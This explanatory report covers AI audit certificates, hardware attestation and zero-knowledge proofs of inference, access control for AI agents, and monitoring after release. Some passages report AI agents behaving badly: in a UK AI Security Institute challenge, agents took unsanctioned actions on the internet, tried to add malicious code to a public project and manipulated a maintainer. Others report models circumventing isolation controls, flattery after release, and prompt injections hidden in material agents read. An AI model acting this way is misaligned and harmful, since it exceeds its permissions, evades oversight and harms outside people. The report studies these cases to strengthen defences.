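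Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the American firm Schellman in January 2025, six months before ISO published the AI-specific rules for certifiers. Anthropic called the certificate independent validation of its framework for managing risk, which is a fair description. But it also listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements. The certificate concerns Anthropic's arrangements for checking how Claude behaves, but a reader could easily conclude that Schellman had verified the behavior itself.

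Automation Anywhere's certificate is easy to misread in a similar way. Its scope mentions language models supplied through Microsoft, Google and Amazon, but A-LIGN certified how Automation Anywhere manages its use of those models, not the models themselves. The rules are meant to prevent this confusion. As NABCB's checklist shows, every certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, and clients may not imply that the certifier has approved a product. The audit also doesn't check legal compliance, so a certificate doesn't prove that a company complies with the EU AI Act.

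Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside the audit's scope. Desai runs Schellman and has a commercial interest in demand for accredited auditors, but the warning also applies to Schellman's own certificates.

### Does following the process make the system safe?

A reader who concludes that the model is safe because the auditor found no exceptions is assuming at least four more things: that the sample represents all the releases, that the company still follows the rule, that the reviewers can recognise a dangerous model, and that the company's controls cover every serious risk.

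Auditors can do a lot to support the first assumption by choosing a large random sample, but they don't vouch for the second. Under ISAE 3000, a conclusion about a process covers only the period of the audit, and the auditor has no duty to do more tests after signing. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers a period ending on 30 June 2026, so by early December it left out the previous five months.

The third assumption is the weakest, as a calculation shows. Suppose *F* releases in a year have a dangerous fault, and reviewers examine a share *c* of all releases and catch a share *d* of the faults in those. If the skipped releases are no more dangerous than the rest, *F* × (1 − *c* × *d*) faulty releases reach users.

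With ten faulty releases, full compliance and reviewers who catch 70% of faults, three faulty models reach users. All three have a valid approval, so the auditor finds no exceptions. If the reviewers catch only 10% of faults, nine faulty models reach users and the auditor's report is the same. The audit estimates compliance (*c*), but safety also depends on the share of faults that reviewers catch (*d*), which may be low for faults that a model hides, as the auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's game found.

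Certifiers do look at the fourth assumption. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to check that the client has identified the necessary controls from its risk assessment, and that this assessment adequately reflects what the client does. But an auditor can hardly expect a control against a danger that no one has recognised.

Defenders of process audits can reply that many harms come from simple lapses rather than a mysterious fault in a model. Someone releases an untested update, forgets to turn a monitor back on, or leaves a former employee's account open because nobody has reviewed access rights. Ordinary controls prevent such failures, and auditors know how to test those controls. The calculation supports this reply when reviewers are competent. If they catch 70% of faults but skip half the releases, 6.5 of the ten faulty models reach users on average, compared with three under full compliance.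 If they catch only 10%, full compliance reduces the number only from 9.5 to nine.

Another defence is that auditors can check a process where nobody can yet measure safety. ISAE 3000 requires criteria that allow reasonably consistent measurement. The claim that a named reviewer approved the release meets this condition, because two competent auditors with the same records should agree on it, but the claim that the model is safe doesn't, at least for the most capable models. When no suitable criteria exist for a whole subject, the IAASB allows an auditor to report on the part that has them. Investigators can also use an approval record to find out whom to question after an accident.

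This is a good reason to ask for a SOC 2 report or a certificate, but it doesn't justify treating either as a safety test. A bank can learn a lot from a SOC 2 type 2 report about whether an AI provider protects the bank's data, but almost nothing about whether the provider's agent might send a payment to the wrong person.

Some auditors are therefore starting to combine process audits with tests of behaviour. Desai describes how the AICPA and a body called AIUC jointly offer a SOC 2 report paired with a certificate called AIUC-1. The certificate involves technical tests of AI agents, which the auditors repeat every quarter.

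## How can hardware or cryptography show which model ran and what it scored?

A company can prove which model it tested, and which one answers its customers, without handing the model to anyone. It can run the model on hardware that signs a record of the software it loaded, or produce a mathematical proof of the calculation, though neither method shows whether the test was good. The hardware method now slows a well-configured system by only a few per cent, and companies already sell services based on it. Mathematical proofs require less trust, but for large models they take roughly 40 to 100 times as long to produce as running the model, and the tools for producing them are still prototypes.

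### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find a second file with that hash. If the CV vendor changed a single weight in its model, the hash would be completely different. The vendor can publish the hash as a *commitment*. Competitors learn nothing useful about the weights from it, but the vendor can't later pass off another model as this one.

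A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. If the vendor signs the statement "the model with this hash passed the bias test", the signature proves that the vendor said so, but the statement could still be false, so an auditor would prefer a signature from something the vendor doesn't control.

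A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), also called an enclave, can supply one. It is an isolated area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter what runs there. The chip also holds a signing key that the operator can't extract. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how an outsider uses that key for remote attestation:

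1. The outsider sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The chip hashes the software that the TEE loaded at launch. It signs this hash, called the *measurement*, together with the random number.
3. The outsider checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the measurement matches approved software, and that the random number is the one just sent. The last check stops the operator from replaying an old report.

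The measurement covers only what the TEE loaded at launch. The model is usually loaded later, so the approved software has to hash it and include the hash in a second signed report.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a complete audit around this idea. They designed it for a developer who won't show the auditor the model and an auditor who won't show the developer the test questions, since the developer could train on them. The audit has four steps:

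1. **Prepare the model.** This step is for TEEs that are too small for the full model. The TEE creates an encryption key and uses attestation to show that the key belongs to approved software. The developer encrypts the model with the key and sends it in. The TEE then *quantises* the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
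2. **Run the test.** A fresh TEE exchanges keys with both the developer and the auditor. It decrypts the model, the test code and the questions, and runs the test in a sandbox so that neither party's software can interfere with the measurements.
3. **Publish the result.** Only one overall result leaves the TEE. A signed statement ties it to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and goes into a public log.
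4. **Check the model in use.** A user connects to a TEE that has fetched the audit statement from the log. When the developer loads a model, the TEE hashes it and stops if the hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, its audit result, the prompt and the answer.

The fourth step prevents the developer from swapping models after the audit, which tests of outputs can't rule out. It also lets a user who received a dangerous answer show a regulator that it came from a model with a good audit result.

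The first step is the weakest, because it lets a developer serve the full-precision model when only the smaller, quantised one was audited. The signature shows that the quantised model was derived from the full-precision one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the quantised model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model.

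### What the prototype cost

The prototype used Nitro Enclaves, a TEE service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. It ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The enclave had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models. Schnabl and colleagues compared it with three other machines (a *token* is a word or part of one):

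| Machine | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure uses the $2.61 cost of the four ordinary cores.

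At these rates, an audit that requires 10 million tokens would take about 63 days and cost about $580 in the enclave, or take 14 hours and cost $12 on the GPU. A developer that updated its model every month would have replaced the audited version before the enclave audit finished.

Most of this delay came from the missing GPU. The enclave made the same four cores only about 10% slower.

### GPUs with their own TEEs

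Recent Nvidia GPUs can join a TEE, which removes most of the delay. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200 when they configured the system well (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). They ran each model on the same machine with the protection on and off, so hardware differences can't explain the result. With a 3% loss, the 14-hour audit would take about 25 minutes longer.

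Standard software did much worse, losing 30–40%. The GPU calculates at its normal speed inside a TEE, but the chips have to encrypt what passes between them, and each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. This delay adds up when software sends commands one at a time. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands and patched the software, the loss on a single GPU fell from more than 35% to under 1%.

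The loss also depends on how many requests the GPU handles together. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites H100 measurements of a 2.9% loss with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. Auditors can usually send test questions in large batches, so their loss should be near the low end.

Model size is a harder limit. Asad and Grunseid tested models of up to 397 billion parameters, but only on a single machine with eight GPUs. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research meeting in May, says that current TEEs are typically not practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Protection also reduces performance more in training than in answering questions, with a loss of 10–13% on eight B200s.

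### Proofs that don't rely on a chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier relies on mathematics instead of the chip maker's signature. The company commits to its model's weights and rewrites the model's calculation as a series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with lookup tables for steps that don't fit this form. It encodes all the intermediate values in a polynomial. The verifier checks the polynomial at a few random points, and random masking keeps the weights hidden.

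Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials rarely agree. If their degree is one million, they can have the same value at no more than a million points. A verifier who picks one point at random from 10³⁷ therefore has at most one chance in 10³¹ of picking one where they agree and accepting a false polynomial.

The same method can prove a test score if the calculation includes the test questions and the marking as well as the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues list accuracy and group fairness among the results a company could prove this way.

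Proofs for small models already take little time. In their tests on an Apple workstation, a proof took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds for a model with 110 parameters and about eight seconds for an image classifier with 3.5 million. If the CV vendor's scoring model were as simple as the 110-parameter model, the vendor could prove the scores of 2,000 applicants in about 20 minutes.

Large language models are much harder. In 2024 the best system needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Two systems published in November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes as an open-source prototype. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented the other and compared the two:

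| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time, relative to running the model | About 71 to 93 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Are the weights hidden? | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token | A whole reply, including random choices between words and where the reply stops |
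| How often the proved version picks the same next token as the usual one | 91–93% | 86% |

The proving times aren't strictly comparable because their baselines differ. FlashProve's figure, which Song quotes from FlashProve's technical report, is relative to the time a fast eight-GPU system takes to read in a prompt. Solberg measured Sable's proving time relative to the time Sable's own software takes to run the model.

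A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents of GPU time, so proving 10 million tokens would take about 2.6 days on one GPU and cost $156. This is faster and cheaper than the 2025 enclave, even though the model is four times as large. But Sable's proofs leak information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model. Sable is therefore suitable only when the weights are already public or the developer trusts the verifier with them.

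The last row of the table shows a problem with both systems. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds slightly differently from one machine or batch to another. A proof needs exact results, so both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. A company would have to serve that version to its customers too, or the proof would cover a different model from the one they use.

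Song, an independent researcher, avoids this by proving random pieces of the ordinary calculation and allowing for normal rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Even at a looser security setting, proving a reply from a very small model took about 103 times as long as generating it, so Song suggests proving only 1% of replies.

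*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a form of sampling that takes much less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. However, each check reveals some of the model's weights.

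### Spot-checks of fine-tuning

Many companies pay a cloud provider to *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on their own data. The customer often never sees the weights, so a provider could skip half of the training and charge for all of it. Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE, a system that lets the customer check samples of the work.

The provider trains on its ordinary machines and divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. It stores the values at the edges of every block and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the hashes. A trusted execution environment (TEE) then recalculates those blocks and compares the results with the stored values. The TEE doesn't have to hold the whole model, so it can run on an ordinary processor.

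The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and the customer checks ten at random, the chance of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Jin and colleagues calculated the chances for an 8-billion-parameter model that a provider fine-tunes on 2,048 examples:

| What the provider does | What the customer checks | Chance of detection |
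|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% of blocks | 99.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 20% of blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks that read in data | 97.8% |
| Substitutes every layer at one step | 20% of blocks | 87.3% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% of blocks | 50.0% |

AFTUNE is therefore good at catching a provider that saves money by doing less work, since that affects many blocks. It is much less reliable at catching a small, deliberate change. In the last row, the change fits inside a single block, so the chance of finding it equals the share of blocks the customer checks.

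Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model took 11–28% longer with AFTUNE, depending on block size. The provider also had to store 179 to 304 GB of data for those 2,048 examples, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. AFTUNE can check a model's answers in the same way. But in the 16-bit format that models commonly use, rounding errors are large enough to hide some tampering, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32 bits for these checks.

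An auditor who already has the weights can use the simpler method of rerunning the same prompts and comparing the results. Song describes TOPLOC, a system that stores a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens, or about 81 MB for 10 million tokens. The fingerprints take little storage, but the method doesn't help a customer or regulator without access to the weights.

### Public logs

A signed audit result is of little use if the company can quietly delete it or show different results to different people. A *transparency log* is a public list that its operator can add to but not edit or delete from. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole list. Changing an old entry would change this top hash, and anyone who had saved the earlier hash would notice.

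Proving that a particular audit result is in such a log takes only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, even if the log has a million entries. Users still need some way to compare top hashes with one another, because a dishonest operator could show them different logs.

Scaramuzza and colleagues also suggest logs as a remedy for what they call the "deployment integrity gap". A zero-knowledge proof covers only the model that the company committed to, so the company could run a different one for its customers. If it had to log every model it loaded, or a hash of every input and output, an auditor could compare the log with the commitment. Remote attestation of the live service would also close the gap.

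An outsider can't tell from a log alone whether it includes every test. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol isn't designed to protect against attacks that block messages, so a developer might be able to cut the connection when a test goes badly and try again with another version of the model. If the log also recorded the start of each test, an outsider could at least see that a test had started but had no result.

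### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the CV vendor's TEE signs a statement that version 4.2 passed a bias test. The test might have used 50 easy CVs, or compared men with women and ignored race. The signature would be just as valid, so someone still has to judge whether the test was relevant and hard enough.

A statement also covers only what the company hashed, so one about the vendor's model wouldn't reveal that an employer had raised the cut-off from 70 to 90. A chatbot with the same weights can also behave differently under a new system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives the model before the user's message. Even more can go unchecked with AI agents. A proof could show that the approved model wrote every step of a transcript, but Song's system, for example, doesn't protect against false information from the tools the agent used.

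A commitment to secret weights doesn't show that the weights are any good. Song mentions an attack in which a provider fills most of a supposedly large model with zeros or other trivial values, so that running it takes very little computation. Every proof about that model would still be correct. An auditor who tested the committed model would probably notice its poor answers, which is a good reason to combine proofs of identity with ordinary tests.

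TEEs also move trust to the hardware maker, which controls the keys behind every signature. In the prototype that maker was AWS, so if Amazon had one of its own models audited this way, it would be vouching for the evidence in its own audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that users can choose which maker to trust. But each extra TEE is another place from which the model or the test questions could leak.

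Published physical attacks have broken the guarantees of some TEEs. This matters more to auditors than to most cloud customers, because a leading AI company may own the machines that run the auditor's test. *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it, and warns that signatures from hardware inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough against a state. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as power consumption. The highest of the proposed AI Assurance Levels, which assumes a well-funded cheat, would need this combined evidence.

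Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the hardware problem, but users have to trust that the cryptography is sound and correctly implemented. FlashProve reduces this risk by proving its protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It tests the program that carries out the protocol but does not prove it correct.

### Products and prototypes

TEEs are widely used commercially. AWS and Google Cloud rent them out, and Microsoft's Azure sells a service that runs AI models inside them. According to Bicakci, Azure publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the surrounding software and the system prompt, and an outsider can check this policy by attestation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute also lets outsiders inspect the software it runs. These services exist mainly to keep customers' data secret from whoever operates the machines. They can show which software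 is running, but they don't attach an audit result to it.

The audit systems are less mature. Attestable Audits, AFTUNE, Sable and FlashProve are research prototypes, most of them with public code, and Bicakci's plan for grant evaluation is a design. In August 2026, one start-up, Attestable (not to be confused with Attestable Audits), announced $20 million in funding and a product based on zero-knowledge proofs. Its speed figures come from a single H100, and Attestable labelled them "alpha" results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a post on a technology company's blog.

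A GPU TEE is probably the best option for an auditor who wants to use one of these methods now, if the model fits on one machine. The software for a signed test would need work, but the computation required is no longer a good reason to refuse one.

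## How does access control limit people and AI agents, and what record does it leave?

Access control consists of the rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may use, change or inspect a system. It can prevent harmful actions, and it can leave a record of who did what and with whose permission. The record is much less useful if several people or AI agents share one identity. Even a complete record doesn't show whether a permitted action served the purpose for which permission was given.

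### The basic controls

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) distinguish *authentication*, which confirms an identity, from *authorisation*, which determines what that identity may do. An engineer at the CV vendor authenticates by signing in with a password and a security key, and authorisation then determines whether the engineer may download the scoring model.

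Companies usually manage authorisation with these tools:

- **Roles** are bundles of permissions that go with a job, so an administrator doesn't have to set every permission for every new recruiter.
- **Least privilege** means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires.
- **Separation of duties** splits a risky action between people. For example, the engineer who trains a new version can't also approve its release.
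- **Access reviews** are periodic checks of who holds which permissions. A manager goes through the list and removes those that people no longer need.

For the CV tool, the rules might look like this:

| Part of the system | Least privilege | Separation of duties | What an access review looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The live service can read them; very few engineers can copy them | A second engineer must approve any copy | Engineers who have changed teams |
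| Training data | Engineers training the model can read the data but not alter it | Whoever relabels CVs can't approve the new labels | Contractors whose project has ended |
| Prompt interface | Recruiters can submit CVs and see scores | Whoever requests a new key can't approve it | Keys that nobody has used for months |
| Deployment settings, such as the cut-off score | A small operations team can change them | A second person must approve a new cut-off or turning off a log | People who kept the right after moving jobs |

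An auditor can test these rules directly by comparing the list of people who have left the company with the list of active accounts, or by looking for anyone who can both train and approve a model. But if the vendor reviews access every quarter, a former contractor could keep a working account for almost three months. Credentials that expire automatically reduce this problem because nobody has to remember to cancel them.

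### One model with two levels of access

Developers also use access control to decide which customers get a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Any paying customer can use Fable 5.2, but its safeguards send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers have to apply for the other version, Mythos 5.2, which is described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An auditor therefore needs to record which product they tested as well as which model, since a cryptographic proof that covered only the weights might be identical for the two products.

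Security professionals apply for Mythos 5.2 through a scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Attacking systems with permission to find weaknesses | The same, on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
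| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Security controls the applicant must have | A second proof of identity at sign-in; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Also phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

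All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, so an independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply for it. Organisations must give their business registration number, and all applicants must describe their security work. For the Red Team tier, a company's own testing team can submit a SOC 2 type 2 report or a security certificate as part of its evidence.

Applicants only have to "attest" that they have the security controls, which here means giving their word. Anthropic's software can enforce some of the rules. For example, if an organisation using the developer console exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. But software can't verify that the organisation carried out background checks.

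After approving a customer, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Some customers who are already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic introduces a system that monitors data on the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic has less data to examine for these customers, so it relies more on the checks it makes before granting access.

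OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak Trusted Access. OpenAI reviews an applicant's identity, cybersecurity work and intended use, and offers two tiers, Blue and Red, with fewer refusals than ordinary customers get. Only organisations can apply for Red, and OpenAI's most advanced cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. The extra access is off until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects, and in the Codex app the user must also switch it on. Approved customers are not allowed to pass the access on to their own customers.

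Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* involves background checks on organisations, including their record of ethical operations. Participants may give access only to their internal security teams and must track how employees use it. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports more than 650 participants. With that many, the developer has to rely heavily on each organisation to control its own staff.

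### When the user is an AI agent

An AI agent often needs to use a person's accounts. If the person gives it their password, the agent can do everything the person can, and the logs will show only the person's name.

OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, is a safer way to share access to an account than giving out the password. If a traveller wants a calendar service to read their airline bookings, they approve the request and the service receives a *token*, a digital pass that gives it limited access to the airline account.

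*AI Identity* (2026) argues that unmodified OAuth is poorly suited to AI agents because it is designed for cases where a person is present to give consent and permission passes only once, from one program to one service. Companies that use it anyway end up either letting the agent reuse the person's token or giving the agent a permanent key with broad permissions. In both cases they lose the accountability OAuth was meant to provide.

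South and colleagues propose an extension with three tokens:

- The **user's ID token** identifies the person. It comes from an identity provider, the service that handles sign-in.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's abilities and limitations.
- The **delegation token** links the two and states what the agent may do. The person signs it, and it should have an expiry time or a way to cancel it. It can also give an address where services record the agent's actions.

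A service checks all three before it grants access. *AI Identity* describes a further precaution, in which a secure vault keeps the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing what it holds then gets nothing usable.

Permissions are harder to trace when one agent passes part of a task to another. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require services to check the whole chain of delegation and would prevent agents from passing on more permissions than they have. But in April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that let every service in such a chain trace the delegation back to the person who started it.

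The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for identifying and authorising AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked companies and researchers how to identify agents, how to tie their actions to a person's authorisation, and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation and excludes those from untrusted sources. An employer could therefore use the resulting guidance for its own recruitment agent, but not to decide whether to trust an applicant's agent.

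The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series on agent identity in October.

### Following one email

Suppose a recruiter named Lopez asks the recruitment agent to invite five shortlisted applicants for job 318 to interviews. With the three tokens, the request would go through these steps:

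1. Lopez signs in, and the identity provider issues an ID token.
2. Lopez signs a delegation token that lets agent 27 read the shortlist and email those five people until 6 p.m.
3. The agent writes an invitation and passes it to the email tool with the tokens.
4. The email tool checks the signatures, the expiry time and whether the address belongs to one of the five applicants.
5. The tool sends the email and adds an entry to the log.

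To find out who authorised the email, an auditor would need roughly these fields:

| Field | Example | What it tells the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December, 14:05:12 | Whether the permission was still valid |
| Person | Lopez, recruiter | Who delegated the task |
| Agent | Agent 27, version 4.2 | Which agent acted |
| Delegation | Token 8841: email five applicants for job 318 until 18:00 | What Lopez permitted |
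| Chain | Lopez, then agent 27 | Whether the task passed through another agent |
| Action | Email tool, send | What the agent did |
| Resource | Message 5520, to applicant 3 | Where to find the text |
| Decision | Allowed under rule 12 | Why the tool accepted the request |
| Approval | None required | Whether a person confirmed this particular action |

Suppose 12 recruiters each run three agents, and all 36 agents share one key. The log would show that message 5520 was sent with that key at 14:05, but not which agent sent it or which recruiter requested it. The key would also need every permission that any of the agents required. If one agent misbehaved, the employer could not cancel the key without stopping all 36.

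Some companies deliberately leave employees' names out of access logs. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that shows eligible business customers when Anthropic's staff have looked at their data. Each entry gives the time, the department, the message and one of two reasons, a safety review or an incident. Entries don't include the employee's name, so a customer can't tell whether ten views came from one person or ten. Entries can arrive two business days late, and the log doesn't cover automated processing. An empty log therefore means no person has looked at the covered data, but software may have analysed it.

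### How often people approve an agent's actions

Asking a person before each risky action fills in the "approval" field of the log, but it may be a weaker control than it looks because people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure doesn't by itself prove that users are careless.

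Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

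The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone with something to lose. The decline over a session may also be partly because people who clicked quickly saw more prompts. But the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

As with the release approvals discussed earlier, the log would show a valid approval for every dangerous command that a person let through.

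Many users also avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, such as allowing anything written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

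Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two existing alternatives to constant permission prompts. Users could confine the agent to a sandbox, which is safe but takes work to configure for each new ability, or turn off all the prompts, which is unsafe in most situations. In August 2026 Anthropic began making a third option, "auto mode", the default. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts return.

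The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Even after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research devised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

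OpenAI's Codex has a similar "Auto-review" mode. In tests Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review.

Agents could also ask people for approval less often, and about something they are more likely to read. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they dislike the design, though, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous permission. South and colleagues suggest a related method: the user describes the permissions in ordinary language, a language model turns them into exact rules, and the user approves the rules. This might hold people's attention better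 than hundreds of prompts.

### Permitted actions and intended purposes

Suppose Lopez had let the agent email anyone. If it then wrote to an applicant's current employer for a reference, every field in the log would be correct. The auditor would see a valid token, an allowed action and a named recruiter. Even an auditor who read the message would miss the problem unless they knew what Lopez had wanted.

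*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a more serious case, in a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and one ran a campaign to manipulate a project's maintainer into giving approval. The agents didn't have to escape the test environment, because they were able to do more within it than the institute had intended.

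A delegation token can include a summary of the agent's goal, which would give an auditor something to compare with the agent's actions. A person or other software would still have to make the comparison.

South and colleagues reasonably reply that narrow permissions limit the harm whether or not anyone reads a log. An agent can't use a resource that its permissions exclude, even if an attacker tricks it or it pursues the wrong goal. A token limited to five applicants' addresses would have blocked the email to the employer, and agents that could read the internet but not post to it probably couldn't have submitted the malicious code. In such cases prevention is better than a log, because a log may reveal the harm only after it has happened.

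But access control works only against harms that someone can describe in advance as a forbidden resource. The token for five applicants wouldn't stop the agent from telling two of them the wrong salary. South and colleagues acknowledge that exact rules suit files and websites better than open-ended tasks, and Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Users under time pressure may also grant broad permissions, as many Claude Code users have. Access control also fails if an agent can get around it, and Bhushan notes that OpenAI's models actively circumvented isolation controls in another set of tests.

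Narrow permissions also make the log easier to audit. With Lopez's token, an auditor checking for wrong salaries would have to read only the messages to five applicants. If the agent could email anyone, the auditor might have thousands of messages to read.

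## What do monitoring and incident reports show after release?

Monitoring can show that a system's inputs or outputs have changed since its release, and incident reports can show that it has caused particular harms. Neither reliably shows how often the system goes wrong, because the correct answers needed to check its outputs often arrive late or never, and public incident databases depend mostly on news coverage.

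### Why tests before release aren't enough

Suppose the CV tool passes all its tests in May and goes on sale in June. By December, employers may be using it for jobs the tests didn't cover, and the vendor may have updated the model. Applicants may have learned which phrases score well, and recruiters may have stopped reading the CVs the tool ranks low. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites the flattering behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 as a problem that emerged after release.

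Tests can also miss a fault that was there from the start, because many AI systems respond differently to the same input at different times. If the recruitment agent mishandles one task in 1,000 at random, a set of 500 tests has about a 61% chance of missing the fault. An employer that gave its agents 10,000 tasks a week would see about ten failures weekly.

### NIST's six categories

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, catalogues what practitioners find difficult about monitoring deployed AI systems. It doesn't measure how many companies monitor their systems or how well they do it. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and extracts from the papers by theme.

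The report divides monitoring into six categories. The last column applies each one to the hiring examples:

| Category | Question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of the applicants it passes whom recruiters then judge suitable |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Minutes of downtime per month |
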